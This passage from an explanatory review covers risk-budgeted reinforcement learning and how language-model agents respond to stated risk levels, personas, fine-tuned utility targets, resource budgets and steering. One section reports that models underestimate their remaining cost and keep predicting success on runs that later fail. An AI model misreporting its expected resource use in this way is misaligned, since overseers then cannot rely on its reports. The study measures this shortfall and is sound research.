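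They also trained separate agents for single risk levels, and these agents' behavior changed less consistently with the risk level. With narrow sensors, the agent trained for a CVaR level of 25% had 1.05 collisions per run, while the less cautious agent trained for 75% had 0.72. With sparse sensors, the more cautious agent again collided more often, 0.76 times per run against 0.63. Two separately trained networks can differ for reasons unrelated to the risk level, whereas a single network shares most of what it has learned across levels. This may be why the single network responded more consistently, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

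Yoo, Park and Woo, in *Risk-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to a much wider family of risk measures, which rank all outcomes from worst to best and average them with any chosen weights. Compared with agents trained for one measure each, their agent scored about 24% lower in a simple simulated running task but about 53% higher in a harder walking task. They suggest that training under many attitudes to risk makes the agent explore more, which helps in hard tasks and only adds noise in easy ones. In a driving task, two of the other methods had similar scores under the same risk measure but very different collision rates, so an owner has to count collisions as well as compare scores.

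### Why extreme pessimism can backfire

Some caution during training can improve even the average result. In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to reach goals, press buttons and push boxes among obstacles, with deductions for each harmful event. Their method ranks the runs in each batch by total reward and gives the worse runs more influence on what the agent learns. In three of the tasks, moderately pessimistic agents earned 17.9, 16.7 and 9.3 on average, while agents trained to maximise the average earned 15.6, 11.5 and 4.1. The pessimistic agents also had smaller deductions.

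An ideal risk-neutral agent could never earn a lower average than a pessimistic one, so the risk-neutral training must have missed better policies. Markowitz and colleagues found that pessimistic agents kept trying a wider range of actions, which makes them less likely to settle early on a mediocre policy. Pessimistic agents also kept working on the situations they handled worst, while optimistic agents concentrated on situations that already went well.

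The benefit has a limit. In the formula that Markowitz and colleagues used, a parameter η controls pessimism, and a run whose reward lies z standard deviations above the middle of a normal ranking gets a weight of

$$e^{-\eta z-\eta^2/2}.$$

At η = 0.5, their usual setting, a run at the 5th percentile counts about five times as much as one at the 95th. At η = 2, it would count about 700 times as much, so the agent would learn almost nothing from its best runs. CVaR discards good runs entirely, so at a level of 5%, a batch of 30 runs leaves only one or two to learn from.

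Markowitz and colleagues report that costs tended to fall as η increased, but only until the agent ignored good outcomes too much. Past that point, more pessimism can raise costs, probably because the agent learns from failed runs what went wrong but not how successful runs avoided it. They advise starting at η = 0.5 and reducing it if necessary.

When a more cautious agent causes more harm than a less cautious one, an owner can tell this kind of training failure from genuine reswitching by scoring both agents on the more cautious agent's measure. If the more cautious agent scores lower, its training has failed. At β = −1, the robot that takes route B loses more parcels than the one that takes route A, but it has the higher entropic score (1.65 against 1.62), so this is reswitching.

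## Training one agent to obey many budgets

The delivery robot's owner may want to change its risk budget from day to day. Most training methods fix the budget before training starts, so the owner needs a way to make the robot obey a range of budgets.

The simplest approach is to train a separate agent for each budget. Each can use a standard training method, and an inspector can test each on its own. But ten budgets take ten training runs, and there is no agent for a budget in between. The agents' realised risks can also fall in a different order from their budgets, as they did with Choi and colleagues' navigation robots. Suppose each agent's realised risk misses its budget by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3. An agent with a budget of 40 will almost certainly cause more harm than one with a budget of 20, but an agent with a budget of 22 will cause less harm than the one with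 a budget of 20 about a third of the time.

The owner can reduce the number of training runs by training agents at a few budgets and blending them to cover the rest. Another option is a budget-conditioned policy, a single agent that takes the budget as an input. It shares what it learns across budgets and accepts any budget, but it has to learn how the budget should affect its behavior. The owner can also train one bold policy and one careful policy and switch between them during a run. The budget then appears only in the switching rule, which an inspector can read.

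### Passing the budget along

A budget-conditioned policy has to spread its budget over a whole run. Craig Boutilier and Tyler Lu introduced the budgeted Markov decision process as a framework for this in 2016. According to Carrara and colleagues, Boutilier and Lu's algorithm needed a finite list of states and a known model of the environment. They extended the approach to agents that learn from experience in continuous states, with a method they call budgeted fitted-Q.

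In this framework the budget is part of the state. At each step, the agent chooses an action together with the budget it will have at the next step. Suppose the robot may cause two accidents per thousand deliveries. It comes first to the arcade, which saves 3 minutes and causes one accident, and later to the steps, which save 5 minutes and cause two. At the first junction, its options include these:

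| Route at the first junction | Budget passed on | Total accidents | Total minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| arcade | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| road | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| arcade | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The agent plots each option as a point and keeps those on the upper edge of the convex hull. That rules out taking the road and passing on a budget of 2, because an even mix of the two arcade options also causes two accidents but saves 5.5 minutes. The agent then mixes the two remaining points on either side of its budget. The robot therefore always takes the arcade. Afterwards, it has a budget of 2 on half of its deliveries, which is enough for the steps, and 0 on the other half, for an average of 1.

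The upper edge is the same for every budget, so in any given state the agent's *estimated* cost never falls as its budget rises. Its true cost can fall as the budget rises only if the estimates are wrong.

However, training may not settle on a single answer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly updates its estimates, and each update shrinks the gap between any two sets of estimates by at least a fixed proportion. An update with this property is a contraction, and repeating it always leads to the same result. The budgeted update is not a contraction. Suppose an agent has a risk budget of 0.01 and can choose between doing nothing and an action that earns 1. If it estimates the action's risk at 0.01, it always takes the action and expects to earn 1. If it estimates 0.02, it takes the action half the time and expects to earn 0.5. A difference of 0.01 in estimated risk becomes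 a difference of 0.5 in expected reward, and the effect is larger where a little extra risk brings more reward.

Carrara and colleagues proved that this problem arises whenever the agent has at least two actions, so they cannot guarantee that training converges or that it has only one possible end point. Training did converge in their experiments. They conjecture that the update is a contraction when reward rises slowly enough with cost. At a discount factor of 0.9, "slowly enough" would mean by less than about 0.11 units of reward per unit of cost.

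An agent's training experience also affects how well it performs at different budgets. In a maze with a risky, rewarding corridor and a safe, less rewarding one, an agent that explored only for reward rarely entered the safe corridor and performed badly at low budgets. Carrara and colleagues instead drew a random budget for each run through the maze, and their agent performed well across the whole range. On the driving and booking tasks, training once with their method worked almost as well as training ten times with different penalty weights.

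### A penalty weight for each budget

Yao and colleagues compared blending and a plain budget input with their own method, constraint-conditioned policy optimisation. They trained agents at budgets of 20, 40 and 60 and tested them at every multiple of 5 from 10 to 70. In Ball-Circle, a ball earns reward for rolling in a circle but must stay inside a smaller safe region. In Drone-Run and Ant-Run, a drone or a four-legged robot must move fast between two boundaries without crossing them or breaking a speed limit. The table gives the average overshoot, which is the amount by which cost exceeds the budget, or zero if it doesn't.

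| Method | Ball-Circle | Drone-Run | Ant-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget as an extra input | 5.32 | 8.66 | 8.47 |
| Blend of agents trained with the PPO algorithm | 3.11 | 9.46 | 5.16 |
| Blend of agents trained with the TRPO algorithm | 4.50 | 47.97 | 0.22 |
| Constraint-conditioned policy optimisation | 0.59 | 0.23 | 3.13 |

On Drone-Run, one of the blends overshot its budget by more than 40, which was the average budget. The same blend did best of all on Ant-Run, so blending can work well but is unreliable.

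The blends are weighted sums. At a budget of 30, the agents trained at 20 and 40 each get a weight of 0.5. At 70, the agents trained at 60 and 40 get weights of 1.5 and −0.5. Probabilities can't be negative, so the blend presumably adds up the agents' motor commands instead of choosing between the agents at random. This can go badly wrong if, for example, one agent would fly a drone to the left of a tree and the other to the right, because the average of their commands flies it into the tree. Tossing a coin before each flight to choose an agent would give an expected cost between those of the two agents, but could cover only budgets between the ones they were trained for.

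The plain budget input has a different weakness. Standard training under a limit adjusts a single penalty weight until the agent's risk meets the budget, but different budgets need different weights. For example, the delivery robot that mixes speeds needs a weight of 2 at a budget of 2% and 0.5 at a budget of 5%.

Constraint-conditioned policy optimisation calculates a weight for each budget. First, it learns to estimate the future reward and cost of each action at a given budget. Each estimate combines features of the situation and action with features of the budget, so what the agent learns about a situation at one budget carries over to others. Next, for each budget b, it solves a small optimisation problem to find a penalty weight λ and a second number η, which controls how strongly the agent favours the better actions. It then makes the probability of each action proportional to

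$$\pi(a\mid s,b)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a\mid b)-\lambda_b\,Q_c(s,a\mid b)}{\eta_b}\right),$$

where π is the current policy and Q with subscripts r and c is the estimated future reward and cost. Finally, it trains the policy to imitate these probabilities, including at budgets for which it has collected no experience.

Removing either part increased the overshoot on Drone-Run, from 0.23 to 3.28 without the separate budget features and to 0.81 without the separate weights. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that solving all these small problems makes training slower than using a single penalty weight.

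### Learning from recorded runs

A robot that learns by trial and error has accidents while it learns. It can avoid them by learning only from recordings of earlier runs, but then it can't try out a budget.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to imitate recorded runs. The network predicts the next action from recent events and two targets: the reward the agent should still earn and the cost it may still cause. After every step, the program subtracts the actual reward and cost from these targets. The remaining budget therefore depends on luck, unlike in Carrara and colleagues' method. A robot that gets halfway without an accident still has its whole budget for the second half and may drive more boldly there.

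The two targets can conflict. If a user asks for a reward of 80 at a cost of 10, but no recorded run achieved both, the network may aim for the reward and ignore the cost. Across five tasks, a transformer given the two targets and no other safeguards averaged 4.4 times the permitted cost. Liu and colleagues solved this by adding copies of good, safe runs to the data, labelled with impossible requests, so that the network learned to put cost first. They also made the policy partly random. The average cost was 0.72 times the limit with both changes and 1.54 times the limit without the relabelled runs.

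They also set target costs higher than any in the recordings. The transformer's actual cost levelled off and stayed below the target. A simpler imitator, given only the current state and the budget, did worse. Its cost rose sharply in one task, and its reward dropped in the others.

How closely such a model can follow a request depends on how often the recordings contain similar runs. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound on the gap between the requested and actual totals, assuming unlimited data and a perfectly trained model. The gap is at most a constant times

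$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2,$$

where H is the number of steps in a run, ε is the chance that a step has an unusual outcome, and α is the smallest share of recorded runs, from any starting situation, that match the request exactly. If one run in ten matches, the bracket is 12. If one in a thousand does, it is 1,002. An ambitious request, with high reward and low cost, is usually a rare one. As stated, the bound on cost only limits how far the actual cost can fall *below* the request. An owner needs a bound in the other direction, which the same argument would presumably provide.

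Bai and colleagues' own method, RCDT, gives more weight to recorded runs with high reward and low cost. It also encourages actions with high estimated future reward and penalises those with high estimated future cost. The weight of this penalty adjusts during training to move the agent's cost towards a single reference value chosen beforehand. The penalty can therefore make the agent safer in general, but it doesn't teach the agent to tell budgets apart, so RCDT still relies on the user's target for that.

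### Switching between a bold and a careful policy

*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) introduces CAPS, a method that trains one policy only to maximize reward and another only to minimize cost. In each state, both policies propose an action. For each action, CAPS adds the cost so far to the estimated future cost, assuming the cost-minimizing policy takes over afterwards. It discards any action whose total exceeds the budget and takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. If both exceed the budget, it takes the one with the lower estimated cost.

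Suppose the robot has caused 3 units of cost and has a budget of 10. If the bold action would add 6 and the careful one 2, both stay within budget, and the robot takes the bold action. With a budget of 8, only the careful action stays within budget. For a given state and cost so far, raising the budget can therefore switch the robot from careful to bold but never back, as long as its estimates don't change. Whole runs may not follow this pattern, because an early bold action changes which states the robot reaches and how much budget it has left.

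Chemingui and colleagues prove that with perfect cost estimates, expected cost exceeds the budget by at most the number of steps times ε, unless even the safest policy would exceed the budget. Here ε measures how much luck in a single step can change the lowest achievable future cost. If every action has only one possible outcome, ε is zero and expected cost stays within the budget. But over 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.1 allows expected cost to exceed the budget by up to 100.

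The method is cheap. On one simulated running task, CAPS took about 24 minutes to train, while the Constrained Decision Transformer took 154.

### Results on a common benchmark

Chemingui et al. and Bai et al. both used a public collection of recorded robot and driving tasks, with the same three cost limits for each task. The table covers the 34 tasks they share. A task counts as within the limit if its cost divided by the limit averages at most 1 over the three limits. Reward is roughly 0 for the worst recorded run and 1 for the best.

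| Method | Agents trained per task | Tasks within the limit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Decision Transformer | one | 23 | 0.53 |
| RCDT | one | 29 | 0.63 |
| TraC, which imitates good runs and avoids bad ones | one per limit | 30 | 0.51 |
| CAPS (from its own test) | one | 30 | 0.45 |

A single agent can nearly match separately trained agents on safety, and RCDT earned more reward than they did. RCDT's lead over CAPS in reward is less certain, because these experiments didn't test the two side by side and results for the same method can differ greatly between papers. On one driving task, the Constrained Decision Transformer's cost was 0.29 times the limit in Chemingui and colleagues' test and 2.51 times the limit in Bai and colleagues'. Bai and colleagues also left out four button-pressing tasks. CAPS stayed within the limit on all four, while the Constrained Decision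 Transformer's cost was about three times the limit.

### What an average violation hides

None of these main scores measures whether a looser budget leads to more harm than a stricter one. Suppose an agent causes 9, 5 and 2 units of harm at budgets of 10, 20 and 30. It causes less harm as its budget rises, the reverse of the intended response, but its average overshoot is zero, which is a perfect score on Yao and colleagues' measure.

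Averaging cost as a share of the limit can also hide violations. Suppose an agent's costs are 18, 12 and 12 at limits of 10, 20 and 40. Its shares are 1.8, 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.9, so the agent passes even though its cost is nearly double the strictest limit. Averaging also makes CAPS look better than it does at any single limit. In its headline result, which averages these shares over three limits, CAPS passed on 34 of 38 tasks. At the individual limits, from strictest to loosest, it passed on 28, 33 and 33.

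Chemingui and colleagues also published separate results for three further limits, so we can check whether cost rises with the limit. Multiplying each share by its limit gives the actual cost. Across the three limits, this cost falls at least once as the limit rises in 7 of the 38 tasks for CAPS and in 9 for the Constrained Decision Transformer. Many of these drops are small, such as from 49 to 46, and could easily be chance because each result comes from only three training runs. The transformer's target reward changed along with its cost limit, so its drops may not be a response to the limit alone.

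In one much larger drop, on a drone task, CAPS's cost fell from about 60 at limits of 5 and 15 to 13.5 at a limit of 30. It also earned more reward at 30, so it had missed a better policy at the stricter limits. The likely reason is that at strict limits CAPS fell back on its careful policy, which it wrongly estimated to be safe. Used alone, that policy had a cost of 72, compared with 32 for the bold one. With a different training algorithm, the careful policy had no cost on this task, so the fault lay in the training and not in the switching rule. An owner can catch this error by running the careful policy on its own before relying on it as a fallback.

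### How budgets get out of order

An agent given a budget outside its trained range can respond in the wrong direction, even if training went well. Suppose an agent trained at budgets of 20, 40 and 60 units of harm causes 18, 20 and 36 units. All three results are within budget and in the right order. If its harm at other budgets follows the quadratic curve through these points, harm is lowest, at about 17, when the budget is 27. Tightening the budget from 20 to 10 then raises harm from 18 to about 22. Neural networks need not follow a quadratic, but ordinary training doesn't prevent them from bending the same way. The simplest protection is to refuse budgets outside the trained range.

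Training at more budgets usually helps, but not always. When Yao and colleagues blended six agents instead of three, the average overshoot across four tasks fell from 16.7 to 12.5, but in one task with a simulated car it rose from 7.8 to 11.9. With too few training budgets, an agent that takes the budget as an input may also not learn to respond to it. Its true level of risk is then the same at every budget, and the budget that looks most dangerous in a test does so by chance.

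Unstable penalty weights can also cause reversals. Suppose the delivery robot must use one speed for every delivery and trains with a budget of 4%. Driving fast has a risk of 7% and driving at medium speed has a risk of 3%, so neither matches the budget exactly. The weight keeps rising and falling around 0.5, and the robot keeps switching between the two speeds. Its final speed depends on when training stops. The same happens with a budget of 5%. If training at 4% stops while the robot is driving fast and training at 5% stops while it is driving at medium speed, the looser budget produces less than half the risk.

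Liu and colleagues argue that changing the budget during training makes this worse, because the weight has to keep adjusting to new budgets and training may never settle. They offer no experiment to support this, but a result from Yao and colleagues fits the argument. A second standard algorithm, given the budget as an extra input, had an average overshoot of 23.7 on Ant-Run, with a standard deviation of 30.4.

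Biased cost estimates also affect the weight. If an agent always underestimates its cost by 2, it will exceed every budget by about 2, but a looser budget will still lead to a higher cost. If it underestimates by 15 at a budget of 20 and is accurate at 30, its true cost is about 35 at the stricter budget and 30 at the looser one. Liu and colleagues warn that such errors are especially likely when an agent learns only from recordings, because the recorded runs come from policies other than the one it is learning.

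## Giving a language model a risk level in its instructions

Suppose the owner of the delivery robots also uses a language model to plan their routes, and writes in its instructions, "Your risk tolerance is 3 out of 10." The owner presumably wants more risk than at 2 and less than at 4, but the 3 doesn't correspond to a defined probability of harm. A budget-conditioned policy learns what its budget means during training, but a language model has learned from text in which people use such scales loosely, and its training doesn't normally compare a stated level with the resulting harm. The model may well take more risk when the number is higher, but how much more depends on the model, the wording and the task.

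### Models start from different places

An instruction to be more careful shifts a model away from its default, and that default differs between models. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured the defaults of nine models given no instruction about risk. In one test, a model chose between a sure number of tokens and a gamble worth 10 tokens on average. They varied the sure amount to find where the model switched away from the gamble. Because the amounts were whole numbers, a switch at about 9.5 counts as risk-neutral.

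GPT-5.6 switched at 9.5 regardless of who would receive the tokens. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.1 when choosing for itself and at 8.0 when choosing for a human, while Kimi K3 switched at 9.6 for itself and 7.8 for a human. The same instruction to be cautious would therefore start from a different point in each model, and sometimes in the same model when the prompt mentions a customer.

The starting point also changes with the stakes. With gambles worth $10 on average, GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral, but with gambles worth $10 million it would give up about 8% of the average to avoid the risk. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure rose from 10% to 24%. Two smaller open models stayed within 4% of neutral throughout. An owner who tests an instruction on small sums may find the agent more cautious than expected with large ones.

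Some models are also sensitive to how a question is presented. Opus 5's switching point moved by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the choices together or one at a time. In three other frontier models, no change in format or wording moved the switching point by more than 0.2 tokens. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the more stable model, but its figures show the reverse. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steady because they just calculate the expected value, which doesn't depend on how the question is phrased.

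In more realistic scenarios, rewording affected models less when the text stated a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing if some quantity fell too low. The switching point then moved by 0.01 to 0.06 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 when the model had to judge for itself how bad a low outcome would be. In some of these scenarios, most of the movement came from adding an instruction to maximise a quantity, and many agents are given a similar instruction alongside any risk level. An owner may therefore get steadier behaviour from a rule with a stated consequence than from an adjective, though the comparison rests on only three scenarios of each kind.

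### One example does not fix the scale

An owner can try to define a risk level by describing how someone at that level would behave. *Engineering Simplicity* did this for three levels. The risk-averse persona would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10, the risk-neutral one $5, and the risk-seeking one $6.

Even an ideal agent could not work out its whole attitude to risk from one such price. An agent that uses the entropic measure with β at about −0.08 per dollar values the toss at $4, and so does an agent that uses CVaR at a level of about 83%. Both follow the example exactly, but for a toss worth $0 or $100, the CVaR agent would pay $40 and the entropic agent only about $8.

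The personas also affected decisions in which risk should not matter. In one task, models played students who ranked four schools for admission. A student rejected by one school moved on to the next on their list without losing priority there, so ranking the schools in their true order of preference was best regardless of the student's attitude to risk. The models put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order without a persona and 18.8% with the risk-averse persona. The neutral and risk-seeking personas also increased errors, but by less.

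The instruction made the models' choices worse, probably because a cautious student would put a less popular school first to be sure of a place. That can be sensible where rejection by one school hurts the student's chances at others, but here it only leads to worse schools. Risk-averse bidders also did worse in the auction task, where the neutral persona helped a little, reducing the average underbid from 2.67 to 1.82.

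The short plans that the models wrote before each bid were a poor guide to whether they had followed the instruction. The risk-seeking persona raised the share of plans with aggressive language from 6% to 66%, but the average size of the bidding errors, pooled over four models, did not detectably change. Claude's large overbids are not visible in that average, so an owner should check the actions of the particular model in use. The study used four old models because they still made enough mistakes to measure, and newer models may respond differently.

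### Ladders of three or more levels

Comparing two risk levels can show that a model responds in the wrong direction, but it takes at least three to show a response that rises and then falls back. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used five. Its agents, all running Llama-3.3-70B, searched for food at nine locations. Location 1 was worth 1 point, location 2 was worth 4, and so on up to 81 points at location 9. An agent lost 10 points if a predator caught it, which was more likely the further out it went. The agents had 120 rounds to learn how likely capture was at each location.

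Okada and colleagues summarised each agent's choices with a number θ, the power to which the agent appears to raise gains and losses before weighing them. θ is 1 for a risk-neutral agent and lower for a more cautious one. The table gives the average θ of 50 agents at each risk level.

| Level | What the persona does when a choice involves risk | θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | intends to take the safe option | 0.00 |
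| 2 | leans toward the safer option | 0.00 |
| 3 | weighs risk and safety about equally | 0.70 |
| 4 | leans toward the bolder option | 1.40 |
| 5 | intends to go for the bold option | 1.46 |

Appetite for risk never fell as the level rose, but the five levels produced only about three kinds of behaviour. At levels 1 and 2, every agent stayed at location 1 in every round, so softening the instruction from "intend" to "lean" made no difference. Most of the change came between levels 2 and 4. Some levels may look alike partly because the fitting method kept θ between 0 and 1.5 and could not measure anything outside that range. Levels 1 and 2 might also differ in a task with safer intermediate options.

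Other personas also show that the plain meaning of the wording is a poor guide to θ. One believed in choosing the highest average payoff and weighing gains and losses evenly, which describes risk neutrality. But its θ was 0.33, so cautious that Okada and colleagues used it as their risk-averse persona in the main experiment. Another thought that "moderate risks are generally worthwhile" and had a θ of 1.43, about the same as level 4.

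The main experiment also measured harm, since each capture is a simulated accident. In the second half of the rounds, the capture rate was 14.5% for agents with the risk-averse persona, 26.6% for those at level 3 and 58.1% for those at level 4. Their average rewards per round were 7.7, 12.1 and 14.7. Going from risk-averse to level 3 added 4.4 points of reward for 12 percentage points of extra risk, while going from level 3 to level 4 added only 2.6 points for over 31. An owner who raised the setting from the middle level, 3, to 4 would more than double the accident rate, which can't be predicted from the wording of the two instructions.

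The style of the instruction also matters. In a smaller trial, Okada and colleagues wrote three sets of instructions, each with five risk levels. Instructions that stated an intention or directly named a tolerance for risk moved θ from 0 to about 1.35. Instructions that described general personality traits moved it only from 0.07 to 0.92, so the model remained slightly risk-averse even when given the boldest personality.

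Other studies with fewer risk levels found the same lopsidedness. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, the models played sellers who set a minimum price over 60 rounds, and only the risk-seeking instruction changed prices. A high minimum can bring in more money but risks losing the sale. By default, the three models set average minimums of 16 to 23, while human sellers averaged 27. So the models were already cautious, which may be why telling them to be cautious changed so little.

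*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* gave models cautious, neutral and aggressive prompts and measured their willingness to take risks on a questionnaire where the lowest possible score is 13. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 15.9 with the cautious prompt, 22.7 with the neutral one and 44.6 with the aggressive one. A version of the same model for mathematics scored 25.0, 27.8 and 33.3, so it was more willing to take risks with a cautious prompt than the other model was with a neutral one.

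| Study | Ordered levels | What it measured | Response as the level rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* | 2, plus the default | sellers' minimum prices | cautious about equal to default, then a rise |
| *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* | 3 | questionnaire scores | a rise at each step in all six models |
| *Engineering Simplicity* | 3, plus the default | bids and school rankings | higher bids from averse to neutral; most ranking errors at averse |
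| Okada and colleagues | 5 | risk taken while foraging | no falls, but almost all the change in two steps |

In these studies, stating a risk level mostly moved risk in the intended direction, but by very uneven amounts. None of them tested a bare number such as 3 out of 10, which gives a model less information than any of the sentences they used. Average risk across many agents can rise smoothly with the stated level even when single runs come out in the wrong order, so an owner needs enough runs at each level for a statistical test.

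### When the situation changes the level

A model may become more or less cautious even when its instructions stay the same. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play poker at four levels of stakes. Every player began with 1,000 chips, and the largest forced bet was 10, 50, 100 or 200 chips, depending on the level. At each level, copies of the same model played 30 sessions of 100 hands against each other.

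Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded most strongly. The share of hands it chose to play fell by about 4.8 percentage points per level, and the share in which it raised the betting early fell by about 3.1. GPT-5.4 cut its early raises more (3.7 points) than its participation (2.3 points). Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed either, though it was already the most conservative player. Most models also became more cautious when they were the only player with fewer chips.

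Playing fewer hands is not necessarily the right response to larger forced bets, because they also make each hand more valuable to win. Claude became cautious mainly by avoiding risky situations, while GPT still entered many of them but escalated less. This difference matters for a risk setting because an instruction to "take less risk" leaves the model to choose between the two approaches. Rong and colleagues varied the stakes but gave no risk instruction, so their results don't show which approach a stated risk level would encourage.

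Other agents can also change how much risk an agent takes. When all six models played at the same table, GPT, the boldest, became bolder, and Gemini, already cautious, became more so. When Okada and colleagues paired their foraging agents, the partners instead moved towards each other, the more cautious one by about 0.7 of a location on average and the bolder one by about 0.4. An agent may therefore take more or less risk in a team than it does when tested alone.

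### Fitting a model to a target attitude

An owner can define a risk attitude exactly with a utility function, rather than describe it in words, and try to make the model follow it. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* tried this with six small models and six target functions. Three of the targets belong to one family, whose parameter is higher for more cautious agents. For example, an equal chance of $100 or $200 averages $150. Its value is $141 under the function with parameter 1, $144 with 0.71, and $179 with −5, which is risk-seeking. Two more targets use the exponential formula behind the entropic measure, and the last weighs losses more heavily than gains.

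The study used each target function to generate choices between many pairs of lotteries, with a little randomness, and the models had to match the function's choices on new pairs. The study tried three methods. The first put up to 40 of the target's choices in the prompt as examples. The second, supervised fine-tuning, changed the model's weights to make it more likely to output the target's choice. The third, direct preference optimisation, trained the model to favour the target's choice over the rejected one, measured against how strongly the original model had favoured it.

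| Method | Choices that match the target |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | no improvement as examples were added |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6% to 96.7% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 84.6% to 98.3% |
| The target function itself | 94.3% to 99.9% |

Guessing would match about half the time, and even the true function does not reach 100% because of the randomness. Preference optimisation beat fine-tuning in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target and was much more dependable. For one exponential target, it raised a small DeepSeek model's accuracy from 57.6% to 90.3%.

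A model can achieve high accuracy without being able to tell neighbouring levels apart. With the $100 or $200 gamble, the targets with parameters 1 and 0.71 differ only for sure amounts between $141 and $144, so a model trained on one would probably score well on the other. A better test would concentrate on the pairs where the two targets differ.

The trained risk attitudes also carried over only partly beyond the domain of the training data. When the models chose among four lotteries instead of two, their accuracy after preference optimisation was still between 71% and 94%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But on a questionnaire about several areas of life, the trained models differed clearly over financial risks and much less over risks to health and safety. Training a model to be careful with money may therefore not make it as careful with people's health and safety.

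Each target needed its own training run, so this method gives the owner a set of models, each with a fixed risk level. To change the level on a running model, the owner would need a budget input or a tool such as a steering vector, which adjusts the model's internal activity.

### Budgets for spending

The closest thing to a numerical risk limit that researchers have tested on language-model agents is a limit on resources, such as how much text an agent generates, how many steps it takes or how often it calls outside tools. These limits restrict resource use rather than harm, but they show what it takes for a model to follow a numerical limit.

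To stay within a budget, an agent needs some idea of how much of it the rest of the task will use. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models could estimate this on four kinds of task, including software repairs and running a simulated warehouse. They recorded each run without enforcing a limit, then replayed it to the same model turn by turn. At each turn, the model had to give a range for how much more it would use or declare that it could not finish within the budget.

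In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On successful runs, their ranges contained the true cost about half the time at best. On runs that eventually failed, they usually still predicted success after using 60% of the budget. Models that were better at a task didn't always make better estimates. On search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (76% vs. 71%), but its ranges contained the true cost less often (23% vs. 37%).

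The models' warnings were still useful. Stopping a run once the model labeled it impossible cut the text generated on failed runs by 28% to 64%, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Training a small model raised its accuracy at predicting whether a task was feasible from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further training, its estimated ranges contained the true cost only 47% of the time.

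Lin and colleagues tested whether models can predict their resource use, while *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* tested whether they obey a limit. The agents, based on two small Qwen models, operated simulated phone apps by writing code. Their instructions gave the total budget, and each turn showed how much was left. Without further training, the larger model finished its task within a 36-step budget only 37% of the time, and the smaller one 19%. After training that rewarded only success, the agents still complied poorly with the budget stated in their prompts.

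Compliance improved once the reward depended on the budget, though no rule made it perfect. The simplest rule, which gave no reward to runs that exceeded the budget, was among the best at producing successes within it. A harsher rule, which gave −1 for exceeding the budget, generally produced the best compliance but fewer successes, perhaps because the agents became hesitant near the limit. Agents trained on six budgets also coped with budgets between and beyond those six, with harder tasks and with a different set of tasks.

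The agents generally used more steps or text when given a larger budget for them. A larger budget for tool calls made little difference, because the number of calls depended mostly on how hard the task was. An agent can therefore stay within its tool-call limit while hardly responding to it.

The agents with step budgets also combined more tool calls into each step when they had fewer steps. They made about 1.9 calls per step with 10 steps, and only about 1.5 or 1.6 with 32. Combining calls saves steps, which is most useful when steps are scarce. This is another case where a single action becomes rarer as the budget grows, even though total spending rises.

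Applying the same method to harm would be harder. A program can count steps exactly, show the agent after every turn how many are left and stop it at the limit. It cannot measure a 1% chance of an accident this way, because a delivery without an accident doesn't reveal whether the risk was 1% or 10%. Training also worked better when agents that went over budget could finish the run without a reward than when the program cut them off at the limit. With a harm budget, that would mean letting the agent cause more harm than allowed while it learns, which is acceptable only in a simulation.

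## Setting caution inside a language model or at its output

The effect of a risk level in an instruction depends on how the model interprets the words. An owner who wants more control can adjust the model's internal activity to make it more cautious, have a separate program choose among several replies under a risk limit, or train the model to follow written safety rules that the owner can change later.

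### Adding a direction to the model's activity

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers that transform them. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model runs. To steer a model towards caution, an engineer collects cautious and incautious replies, records the activations they produce at one layer, and subtracts the incautious average from the cautious one. The result is a direction v, known as a steering vector. Whenever the model writes, a program adds a multiple of v to the activations h at that layer:

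$$\tilde h = h+\alpha v .$$

The owner can adjust the model's caution by changing the strength α, without retraining the model or rewriting its instructions. Here, a higher α means more caution.

The push is proportional to α, but the change in behaviour need not be. Suppose each unit of α adds 1 to x, the model's score for refusing a dangerous request minus its score for complying. The chance of refusal is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If x starts at −4, the first unit of α raises that chance from 2% to 5%, and the fourth raises it from 27% to 50%.

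That response is uneven, but it never reverses direction. Strong pushes cause a different problem. Most language models rescale their activations to a standard size at each layer, so adding a large αv shrinks whatever the activations contained before. If h and v are equally long and at right angles, the push makes up half of the squared length at α = 1 and 99% at α = 10, so little of the user's question remains.

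To test the limits of steering, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small models towards 150 concepts, such as using emojis, giving an explicit warning or mentioning machine learning. They generated 1.4 million replies, using 50 prompts and up to 45 steering strengths. Another language model labelled each reply as under-steered if it lacked the concept, over-steered if it no longer answered the prompt coherently, and successful otherwise.

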